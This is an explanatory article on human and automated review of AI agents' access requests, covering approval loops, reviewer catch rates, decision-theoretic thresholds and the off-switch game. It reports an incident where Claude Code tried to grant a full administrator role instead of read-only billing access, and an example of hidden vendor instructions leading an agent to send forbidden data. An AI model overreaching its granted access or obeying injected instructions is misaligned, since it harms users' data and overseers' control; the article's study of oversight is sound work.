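# Human confirmation of access-control decisions made by AI agents

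## Access-control decisions and the approval loop

Human confirmation is a safeguard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's data, accounts and computer systems with little supervision. Before certain actions, the agent or the software around it stops and asks a person to approve. Many of these actions involve access, such as opening a private file, using a password or giving an account a new role. The person who answers is making an access-control decision, which means deciding whether someone or something may use a resource. The practice is now common enough to appear in technical standards. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts.

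### Access, authorisation and least privilege

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *access control* as granting or refusing specific requests to use information or the services that process it. It defines *authorisation* as either the privileges that a user, program or process holds or the act of granting them. The terms predate AI agents, but neither definition assumes that the party requesting access is human, so both can apply to an agent.

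Least privilege is the principle that a party should hold only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle its classic statement in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the list of programs to audit after someone has misused a privilege. In their airline example of divided authority, a reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings, but the airline might withhold the power to print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management. NIST's *least privilege* entry likewise ties the minimum to "assigned tasks". Because the minimum depends on the task, nobody can judge whether a grant of access is too wide without knowing what the task was.

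Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also includes a term for something close to a confirmation request. A "prescript" is a rule that people must follow before they gain access to an object, and it is meant to give someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

### Agents and their tools

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. That paper, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's essay on trustworthy agents emphasizes self-direction, describing a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST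 draft, emphasizes autonomous decisions and actions under limited human supervision. These definitions differ more in emphasis than in which systems they would include.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of an agent as a language model, a system prompt that defines the agent's function, a memory, and a set of tools. The agent acts through its tools. A language model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a call containing the tool's name and inputs, such as a command to run on a computer. Ordinary software reads the call, executes it and returns the result to the model. A check on the agent can go between the writing of the call and its execution.

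### Two kinds of access decision

An agent can request access or decide whether to grant it. A coding agent, for example, may need to read a credentials file or change a setting on a cloud account as its next action. A person, a rule or another program then determines whether it can.

In other systems, a model decides on behalf of a user or an organisation whether to grant requests from apps, tools or colleagues. Wu and colleagues designed a "permission assistant" that learns from a user's earlier choices which data the user would share with which tool. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tests the idea on smartphone permissions, using 307 short statements of users' privacy preferences and comparing the models' decisions with 14,682 made by smartphone users.

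An agent that requests access for itself errs if it takes more than its task needs. A model that rules on other parties' requests errs if it refuses or allows more than the user prefers or the organisation's policy specifies. People are often the default reviewers in the first case, but in the second they may see only the requests that the model hands back to them. One product can include both kinds of system. Wu and colleagues propose putting their assistant in the software around an agent, out of the agent's direct reach, where it would rule on the agent's requests for data.

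### The billing-role incident

Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* briefly describes an incident inside the company in which Claude Code, its coding agent, sought too much access. The task was to provision read-only billing access, which would let the holder see a cloud account's costs but change nothing. Claude instead tried to use a role with full administrative control at the root of the account. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can assign to a person or program. An automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person, detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

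Anthropic does not say who was to hold the role or why Claude chose it. Someone with full administrative control can presumably read the bills, so the task would have succeeded and the user might not have noticed anything wrong. The choice was still an overreach, an action beyond what the user had asked for.

The incident also combined two access-control decisions: whether the agent could run a command, and who could administer the whole account from then on. The command itself granted access, so approving it would have settled both.

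### The approval loop

Human confirmation runs through five steps. Here is how they would look if a person had been reviewing the billing request.

1. The agent proposes an action. Claude writes a command that would attach the administrator role to some account. Nothing has happened yet.
2. Something decides whether to ask. In Claude Code this can be a standing rule, which settles a whole class of actions in advance. Anthropic has the software check the user's deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match wins. In Codex, the coding agent of the rival company OpenAI, the user picks a policy: OpenAI offers one that asks before any command outside a trusted set, one that asks when the agent needs to go beyond its sandbox (a walled-off area in which it may work freely), and one that never asks.
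3. The software shows a request. In Claude Code's manual mode this is a permission prompt, a confirmation request about one single action that is about to run.
4. A person answers. Besides "yes" and "no", the prompt often has a "yes" that also covers similar commands in future.
5. The software enforces the answer, and may keep it. After a "yes" the command runs. After a "no" with a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason for the denial and carries on with the task. "Yes, and don't ask again", for a shell command, becomes a standing rule in a settings file and applies to later sessions on the same project. A developer may also collect the answers as feedback for training a model.

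Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access to every object. They advised scepticism towards any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as step five does, because the authority behind that result may have changed since. With an agent, the task may have changed as well. A rule that a user saved while setting up a test account will still apply when the agent starts working on the real one.

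OpenAI separates the approval loop from the sandbox. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy determines only when Codex must ask. Codex can ask for approval to leave the sandbox or use the network, so a reviewer who says yes without looking may let through an action that the sandbox would otherwise have blocked.

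### Requests from the model and requests from the software

Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents lists two different triggers for step two. The software requests user input when no rule or mode has already approved a tool call, or when the model initiates a question to the user.

In an example from the company's essay on trustworthy agents, Claude is filing business receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. It would pause because it noticed a gap in its own knowledge, not because a rule required it. The developer could also require confirmation before Claude submits any expense, but if that requirement is only a line in the model's instructions, the pause still depends on the model following them. According to Anthropic's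 documentation for Claude Code, instructions shape what Claude tries to do, whereas the software enforces the permission rules whatever the model tries.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and had Claude classify its reasons for stopping. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12 per cent of the reasons, and requests for approval before an action another 11 per cent. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude was classifying its own behaviour, and the data come from a single product used mostly for programming. Anthropic also notes that the classifications don't measure whether Claude paused at the right moments.

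In the billing case, each trigger has a weakness. For the model to request confirmation, Claude would have had to notice that the role it had just chosen was too broad. A software rule could have caught every command that attaches a role, whether or not Claude noticed a problem. But the rule would also catch commands that attach the correct, read-only role, and the person reviewing the command would have to tell the two roles apart.

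### What the reviewer would need to see

A Claude Code permission prompt for a shell command shows a short description, the command itself and a line stating that the command requires approval. If the description had read "Grant billing access", it would have been true of both the right role and the wrong one. The command would have contained the role's name, so a reviewer who knew the cloud provider's roles might have noticed the mistake and rejected the command, but many reviewers would not have.

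To notice the mismatch, the reviewer needs to see the original request next to the effect of the command. The request has two limits, "read-only" and "billing". To check the first, the reviewer needs to know whether the role lets its holder change and delete things or give access to others. To check the second, the reviewer needs to know what the role covers, which here was the entire account. It also matters who will hold the role and for how long. Because least privilege involves comparing the role with narrower ones, it helps to know that a narrower role exists. Otherwise the reviewer can see that the grant is wide but not that it is wider than necessary.

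Not all of this is easy to supply. The agent's own summary is an awkward source, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may well describe its action in terms of the misunderstanding. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, how it could prove its authority to perform a particular one, and how to bind the agent's identity to that of the human who authorises it. These are questions for public comment, on which NIST may base a demonstration project. On the project's page, 

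The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, is still soliciting comments, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* now summarizes those it has received.

### Why phone permissions fit agents badly

Agent products have borrowed from the permission requests that most people know from their phones. Phones have used two models. With install-time permissions, the user decides while installing an app what it may access. Phone platforms have largely converged on runtime permissions, where the user decides whether to allow access when the app first tries to use something, such as the phone's location.

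Wu and colleagues argue that neither suits an agent. Install-time permission works only if the developer knows in advance what the app will need. An agent works out its steps as it goes, partly from what its tools return, so nobody can list in advance the resources it will need. Booth and colleagues likewise ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Wu and colleagues observe that, because an agent can only use the tools and data it knows about, designers often give it unrestrained access, which breaks least privilege from the outset.

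Runtime permission avoids the guesswork, but the user has to answer more questions. It works on a phone because an app needs only a few resources, usually while the user is already using the app. An agent may need many pieces of data for one task, and the user has delegated that task in order to do something else.

Phone permissions can also be too broad for agents. Each one covers a kind of resource, but whether an agent should share something often depends on the task. Wu and colleagues give the example of a faulty or malicious travel tool that directs the agent to include a passport number when booking a domestic flight. The same number might be appropriate for an international flight. Similarly, in the billing case, a one-time permission to "manage roles" would have covered both the role the user wanted and the one Claude picked.

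Wu and colleagues think install-time permission, an older model, could still work when a user first connects an agent to an outside account through OAuth, a standard for giving one service a token with limited access to another.

### Measuring a reviewer

Three rates describe how a reviewer, human or model, performs. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised requests it refuses, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The table applies these rates to three imaginary reviewers who receive the same 100 requests, 4 of them harmful and 96 harmless.

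| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 4) | Harmless requests refused (of 96) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attentive | 3 | 0 | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Inattentive | 0 | 3 | 97% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Strict | 4 | 20 | 76% | 100% | 20.8% |

A reviewer who catches most harmful requests can have the same approval rate as one who catches none. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, which could therefore reflect either careful review or a habit of approving everything. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

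A catch rate is harder to measure than an approval rate because someone has to know which requests were harmful. Anthropic measured one in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers by replacing a single prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. This is much better evidence about attention than the approval rate, although the testers were working in a study environment and had no projects of their own to lose.

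The strict reviewer catches every request it should, but it also stops about one harmless request in five. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request does. The rates don't measure this, because a deleted scratch file and an administrator role in the wrong hands each count as one miss. The billing request would count as a miss even if nobody had ever abused the role, since the user had authorised nothing beyond read-only access.

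## How an agent decides when to ask

The simplest policy is a list of actions that always need approval. The list in OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes the safeguards on an early web-browsing agent, includes financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. OpenAI considered a few tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, too risky to allow at all.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop, has a longer list, sorted by how much the user must do.

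| What the user must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Take over from the agent | The last step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning |
| Confirm right before the action, every time | Deleting data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or API keys (passwords for programs); sending messages; installing downloaded software |
| Allow it explicitly in the original request | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading files; sending sensitive data for a use the user has approved |

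In its guide for developers, OpenAI advises letting the agent do as much safe work as it can and pause immediately before the risky step. Typing sensitive data into a web form already counts as sending it. One confirmation request can cover several risky actions if they are well defined and about to happen, but not vague future steps. Text on a web page or in an email never counts as permission. A later version of the guide condenses much of this into a rule that the agent should confirm purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse, with a pointer to more specific guidance.

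A list sorts actions by category, however, and an action's category is often a poor guide to the individual case, as with the right and wrong roles in the billing incident. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that such rules produce routine interruptions, which train users to approve even the most important alerts without checking them. They built a small model that decides case by case whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse.

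A list can also miss harm that isn't visible in any single action. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note cause the agent to send prohibited material. That step passes every check because it is forbidden only in light of the user's earlier instruction and what the agent has done so far.

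Even an agent that decides case by case has to distinguish between reasons for stopping. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, separates requests for authorisation from requests for missing information. For example, an agent needs information if it doesn't know which cloud account the user means, but it needs authorisation if it knows the account and the user never mentioned changing roles.

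### Horvitz's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice between acting and asking as a problem in decision theory. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and could bring up the calendar or draft an appointment. A classifier, trained initially on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user or went ahead.

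The program needs a value for each outcome to choose between acting and doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is *p* times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − *p*) times the value of an unwanted one. The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the lines cross at a threshold above which acting is better.

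The agent's third option, besides acting and doing nothing, is to ask. A needless question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is worse than simply doing it. Asking is therefore best when *p*, the probability that the user wants the action, falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the agent should do nothing, and above the higher one it should act without asking.

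The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more disruptive, so LookOut should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. Horvitz also timed people and found that they spent longer on longer messages before opening the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

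LookOut was unlikely to do anything worse than open an unwanted calendar. An agent that handles access can do much more damage, and its guess about what the user wants doesn't give it authority to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to language-model agents and adds privacy harms and the difficulty of reversing mistakes to the factors compared. It also adds a rule that, while authorisation is unknown, the agent may ask but may not carry out an external action, whatever the expected benefit. Even an agent that is 95 per cent sure the user would agree to grant access may not grant it without authorisation.

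### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would have its own reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot's only goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure how much a proposed action would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The human knows how much the action would benefit her, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly.

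Suppose the robot puts a 60 per cent chance on the action being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance on it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she allows only good actions, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 6 more than the next-best option, switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human allows the action only if it is good for her, so deferring lets the robot avoid harming her. The same logic underlies the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

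The proof holds only if the human's answer depends on what the action is worth. If she pressed the off switch at random, a robot that waited for her would sometimes act and sometimes be switched off, which on average can't beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

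For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from deferring:

gain = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the robot's best guess)

A person's responsiveness is how much more likely they are to allow an action when its value rises slightly. Greater uncertainty makes deferring to them more attractive, but only in proportion to their responsiveness.

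A reviewer who approves everything has a responsiveness of zero. If the robot expects an action to be harmful (μ below zero), such a reviewer always approves it against the robot's best guess, and the gain from deferring becomes −|μ|. Deferring is then as bad as taking the action without asking. The imperfect human whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse does less harm because she errs mainly when little is at stake, whereas careless reviewers also approve harmful actions when the stakes are high.

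A designer can make an agent too uncertain. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. An overconfident agent has the opposite problem, because it expects to gain little from asking.

### What a request is worth

The off-switch game makes asking free. A simple model can add a cost and an imperfect reviewer. The user wants an action with probability *p*, in which case it brings a benefit *B*. Otherwise it causes a loss *L*. Asking costs *c* in time and attention. The reviewer approves every wanted action and refuses unwanted ones with catch rate *h*. The agent's options are then worth:

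- acting without asking: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- refraining: 0
- asking: *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*

With the illustrative values *p* = 0.6, *B* = 10, *L* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, acting is worth −2, as in the robot example, and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. In Anthropic's study, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. With a catch rate of 0.136, asking is worth about −1.4, so the agent should refrain.

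Asking is better than refraining only if *h* exceeds about 0.31, but it is better than acting without permission once *h* exceeds about 0.06. Almost any reviewer therefore looks worthwhile if the only alternative is an agent that acts without permission. Comparing asking with refraining is a stricter test. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents the option to refrain by letting them quit tasks in ambiguous or risky situations, and reports that adding quit instructions to their prompts substantially improved safety.

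The catch rate also changes how sure the agent should be before it asks. With the same values for *B*, *L* and *c*, Horvitz's two thresholds are as follows.

| Catch rate | Value of asking at *p* = 0.6 | Asking is the best option when *p* is between |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.05 and 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.525 and 0.95 |
| 0.136 | −1.4 | 0.65 and 0.82 |

The agent should ask about nearly everything if the reviewer is perfect. If the reviewer is poor, it should ask only when acting and refraining are almost equally good, because a bad answer then does little harm. The agent should never ask if the reviewer's catch rate is below 0.075.

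The model leaves out two features of reviewing. Reviewers sometimes refuse harmless requests, which lowers the value of asking. They may also change a request instead of refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that returns control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs. A reviewer who swapped the administrator role for the read-only one would have prevented the harm and still completed the task.

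The least certain input is probably *p*, which an agent has to estimate. Similarly, a model that judges access requests needs a confidence threshold for referring them to the user. Training can also teach an agent when to ask without an explicit calculation. Either way, an agent that misreads the task will tend to overestimate *p* and not ask.

### When each request weakens the next

The catch rate, treated as constant so far, falls as reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five actions a day with one who receives five hundred. The first can read each request carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless action, the second is in the habit of clicking "approve" and may let a malicious one through. Sending more actions for review can therefore make a system less safe.

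To illustrate the effect in the model, suppose the reviewer catches every unwanted action on the first request, but each request lowers the catch rate for the next by 5 per cent of its current value. With the earlier figures, the first request is worth 5.5, the tenth about 2.5 and the twentieth about 0.5. From the twenty-fourth request on, the agent would do better to refrain than to ask.

This means each question has a downside beyond taking the reviewer's time. If an agent has 20 such requests to make and asks a trivial question first, answering that question adds a loss of 0.5. It also makes the reviewer slightly less attentive to each of the 20 requests, which adds a total loss of about 5.1, or ten times as much. An agent that weighs every request separately will miss this effect and ask too often.

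*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates ten-task sessions in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. It finds that the ranking of policies for when to ask changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. A more robust finding is that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

Some questions also tire people more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores an agent by the reward it earns on its task minus a weighted penalty for using the user's attention. That penalty counts the questions and adds further penalties based on how demanding and how justified each one is.

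Users can also stop reviewing requests in a single step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session, and after that they caught no problems even in the important requests.

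### Where to place confirmations in a long task

Many agent tasks have several steps, so the agent also has to decide how far to go before it checks with the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet, and seven of them disliked confirming only at the end.

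The participants usually handled mistakes in the same way. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirmation-diagnosis-correction-redo pattern.

They turned the pattern into a model that minimises the expected time to finish a task correctly. Each step has some probability of success, and after one error every later state counts as wrong. Checking often costs time in confirmations. Checking rarely means that the user has more steps to search and the agent more work to redo when something goes wrong. For each possible gap between checks, the model adds up:

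1. the time to confirm the current state
2. if the state is correct, the expected time for the rest of the task
3. if it is wrong, the time to find the first error, correct it, redo the affected steps and then finish, averaged over the places where the first error might be

The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the best next checkpoint from each step. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70 per cent chance of success or less. At 99 per cent, it scheduled only the check at the end.

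Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person tried both the model's intermediate checks and a single check at the end. With intermediate checks, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time on average (229 seconds instead of 265), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

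The saving depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early, made little difference for errors in the middle, and added 4.5 per cent for late ones. Every task in the main comparison contained an error, but at the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and an extra check would only add time. The average saving in use would therefore be smaller than 13.54 per cent. The experiment did not test having people confirm every step, although in simulations the model's schedule was slightly faster than random checks at any frequency.

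### Harm that redoing the work cannot repair

This model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. That is reasonable for a shopping cart, but not for sharing data. If the agent in the invoice example emails the auditor all the invoices at step four, and the user notices at a checkpoint after step six, the user can have the agent send the correct totals, but the auditor still has the invoices. The model would count only the minutes spent on the repair.

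Granting access can be hard to undo. An organisation can revoke an administrator role within seconds of noticing it, but it cannot take back copies of data that someone made in the meantime.

The timing of the check also matters, because only a check before the action can stop a leak. A permission prompt holds an action until the reviewer answers, while Zhou and colleagues' confirmations look back over steps that the agent has already completed. A time-based schedule may not include any check before the action, especially if the agent is reliable. At 99 per cent reliability per step, about 15 per cent of 16-step runs would still contain a mistake, and the single check would come after all 16 steps.

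The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they look at it, but in five of the 40 trials in the first study, they failed to identify one.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is too narrow a measure. They propose adding money, emotional burden and risk to the model, and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. That would restore a short fixed list of actions that always need confirmation, alongside the calculation, much like OpenAI's rule to confirm immediately before a risky step.

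A mandatory checkpoint still needs a good reviewer. If the loss in the earlier example rises from 20 to 200, asking is better than not acting only when the reviewer catches more than 93 per cent of unwanted actions. With a less attentive reviewer, the agent should leave the data where it is or find a way to do the task that exposes less data.

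## Letting a model judge access requests and refer the doubtful ones

A model can settle the clear requests and refer only the uncertain ones to a reviewer, who then has fewer to judge. This is called deferral, and the permission assistant that Wu and colleagues propose can work this way.

### Inputs, confidence and thresholds

The model needs some evidence of what the user wants. This can be a record of the user's earlier decisions or a privacy statement, which is a short text the user writes during set-up. The statement may contain general attitudes ("I am very concerned about my privacy") or specific rules, such as sharing location only for navigation. The model also needs information on who is requesting access, which resource they want, and what the user is doing at the time.

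For each request, the model returns a decision, usually with a reason, and the software measures the model's confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the software enforces the decision. Otherwise, it asks the user.

A wrong grant often does more harm than a wrong refusal, so a model should need more confidence to allow a request than to refuse one. In the earlier calculation, asking a perfect reviewer was the best option when the probability that the user wanted the action was between 0.05 and 0.975. With those values, a model could refuse on its own if it was 95 per cent confident that the user didn't want the action, but could allow it only if it was 97.5 per cent confident that they did.

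Referring doubtful requests to a person only works if the model is right more often when it is more confident. A model that was 99 per cent sure of every decision would never refer one. Wu and colleagues have the model state its confidence as a number, and cite research that found such numbers reliable. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, by Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, uses token probabilities instead. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before choosing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "deny" a probability of 0.9 where the decision goes, its confidence in refusing is 90 per cent. Groschupp and colleagues cite evidence that token probabilities are more reliable than stated confidence where safety matters.

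### Testing the design on phone permissions

Groschupp and colleagues chose phone permissions for their test because people already know them. Their 307 participants, from the UK and the US, wrote privacy statements by answering four questions. They then decided whether to grant requests from 14 popular Android apps to access the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos.

Some requests named only the app and the resource. Another 27 came with a scenario, and the researchers sorted these by whether the request made sense.

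| Type of request | Example | Expected answer | Share of decisions that refused |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Essential (6) | The user starts a video call in WhatsApp, which asks for the camera | Allow | 8% |
| Sensitive (6) | The user likes a post on Instagram, which asks for the camera | Refuse | 55% |
| Discretionary (15) | Netflix offers to adjust the volume to background noise and asks for the microphone | None | 54% |

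The refusal rate for sensitive requests is surprisingly low, given that these requests bring the user no apparent benefit or are unrelated to the app's purpose. Groschupp and colleagues suspect that participants trusted well-known apps regardless of what the apps requested.

The participants made 14,682 decisions. Six language models judged the same 111 requests, at first without any privacy statement. Depending on the model, they agreed with the majority of participants on 75 to 86 per cent of requests. All the models allowed every essential request. Of the six sensitive requests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. The majority of participants refused four. Some models allowed sensitive requests when the justification sounded plausible, reasoning for example that a booking app is a location-based service and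 so needs the user's location.

Matching the majority doesn't help a user who disagrees with it, and disagreement was common. More than 75 per cent of participants made the same choice on only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests. Without a privacy statement, GPT-4o matched individual decisions 66.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 38 per cent for one participant and 90 per cent for another.

Adding each participant's statement raised GPT-4o's average only to 70.4 per cent and widened the range to 22–100 per cent. One participant gained 55 percentage points and another lost 33. Those who gained most had written blunt statements that matched their behaviour, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". Some of those who lost most had written equally blunt statements and then done the opposite.

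The study found little sign that better questions produce better statements. Longer statements went with slightly higher agreement. Asking about phones rather than privacy in general made no clear difference, nor did letting a chatbot ask follow-up questions.

### Why following the user can be less safe

A user who writes that they grant every permission an app wants has, in effect, told the model to give Instagram access to the camera when they like a post. A model without that instruction might well refuse. Groschupp and colleagues found that, in rare cases, a model personalised with a user's statement granted access that it would otherwise have refused and that the researchers also thought it should refuse, particularly when the statement was very permissive.

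On average, the statements made the models more careful. GPT-4o's wrong grants, in which it allowed something the participant had refused, fell from 16.4 to 10.4 per cent of all decisions. Mistral's also fell overall, but on sensitive requests they doubled from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent. In those cases, the statement led the model to allow access that the participant who wrote it refused when the request came up.

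Copying users' decisions perfectly would not solve the problem, because participants themselves allowed 45 per cent of the sensitive requests. A model that matched every decision would have an agreement rate of 100 per cent but, by the researchers' standard, a catch rate of only 55 per cent.

### What counts as a correct decision

Because users make mistakes too, Groschupp and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the model's decisions. Each participant saw up to eight decisions by GPT-4o, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. This produced 1,298 responses, 611 of them about cases where the participant and the model had made opposite decisions about allowing access. In 49 per cent of these 611 cases, the participant came to prefer the model's choice. In 42 per cent they still disagreed, and in the rest they weren't sure.

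Participants accepted the model's decision much more often when it was stricter than their own than when it was looser. They agreed with about 60 per cent of the decisions that refused access they had allowed, but with only 27 per cent of those that granted access they had refused.

Some of this may be persuasion. The participants read the model's reasoning before they answered and saw no equally fluent argument for their original choice. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which reasons were right and which were merely convincing.

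They nevertheless use the responses to estimate how often the model was right. They start with the share of decisions on which the model and the participant agreed, then add the share of disagreements in which the model turned out to be right. For requests without a scenario, the model agreed with participants 71.0 per cent of the time, and participants preferred its choice in 54.9 per cent of the disagreements they reviewed:

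71.0 + 29.0 × 0.549 = 86.9 per cent

The estimates range from 79 to 99 per cent, depending on the type of request and on who decides what was right. The four scores below are all for the same GPT-4o decisions on sensitive requests, and they show how much it matters who decides.

| What counts as correct | Score on sensitive requests |
|---|---:|
| The participant's first decision | 55% |
| Agreement, plus disagreements where participants came to prefer the model's choice | 79% |
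| Agreement, plus disagreements where the model gave the researchers' expected answer | 93% |
| The researchers' expected answer in every case | 87% |

The 93 per cent figure is too generous because it counts every agreement between model and participant as a success, even when both allowed something the researchers thought they should refuse. The 87 per cent figure is a better measure of how well the model protects users from unnecessary access.

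The choice of standard can also reverse the ranking of two models. In one scenario, a user planning a trip three months away starts a search on Airbnb, which asks for the user's current location. The researchers classed the request as sensitive, but most participants allowed it. GPT-4o did better than Mistral by the researchers' standard but worse by the participants'. With privacy statements, GPT-4o refused the request for 88 per cent of participants and agreed with only 33 per cent of them, while Mistral refused it for 11 per cent and agreed with 70 per cent.

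The user's preference is a reasonable standard because the data belongs to the user and there is little else to go on for a discretionary request. But a quick answer to a prompt is weak evidence of that preference, and a log of past approvals may be weaker still if the user gave them without looking. An expert can often say whether a task needs a piece of data, which is the test for least privilege, but not how much a particular person minds sharing it. It would therefore be reasonable to let expert rules block clearly unnecessary requests, even if the user's statement would allow them, and to follow the user on the rest. In a company, the employee's preference counts for less because the data usually belongs to the employer.

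### What a confidence threshold achieves

GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher on requests where more participants had made the same choice as the model, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97 per cent and had no detectable relationship with how far participants agreed. GPT-5 did not provide token probabilities. A developer who switches to a newer model may therefore get better decisions but lose the signal used to decide when to ask.

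For systems where security matters most, Groschupp and colleagues recommend a high confidence threshold for allowing requests and a moderate one for refusing them. In their example, GPT-4o needed 100 per cent confidence to allow a request and 50 per cent to refuse one. It then decided 64.3 per cent of requests without allowing any that the participant had refused.

GPT-4o seems to have made no wrong grants at this setting because it made virtually no grants. With only two possible answers, a refusal almost always has at least 50 per cent confidence, which is enough for it to take effect, but hardly any grant can reach the required 100 per cent. The study's other figures imply that GPT-4o refused about 65 per cent of all requests, almost exactly the share it decided without referral at this setting.

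Out of 100 requests, this setting would work out roughly as follows:

- The model refuses 45 that the user would also have refused.
- The model refuses 19 that the user would have allowed.
- The user decides the remaining 36, and refuses about 10 of them.

Users would have allowed about 44 of the 100, so the model blocks more than two in five of the requests they would have approved. Some of those refusals may be improvements, because participants often accepted the stricter choice after reading the reason. Others would break a feature the user wanted or leave an agent unable to finish its task, and the user might never learn why.

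The requests that reach the user also still need attention, because the user would refuse more than a quarter of them even though the model was inclined to allow them all.

### Learning from past decisions and from other people

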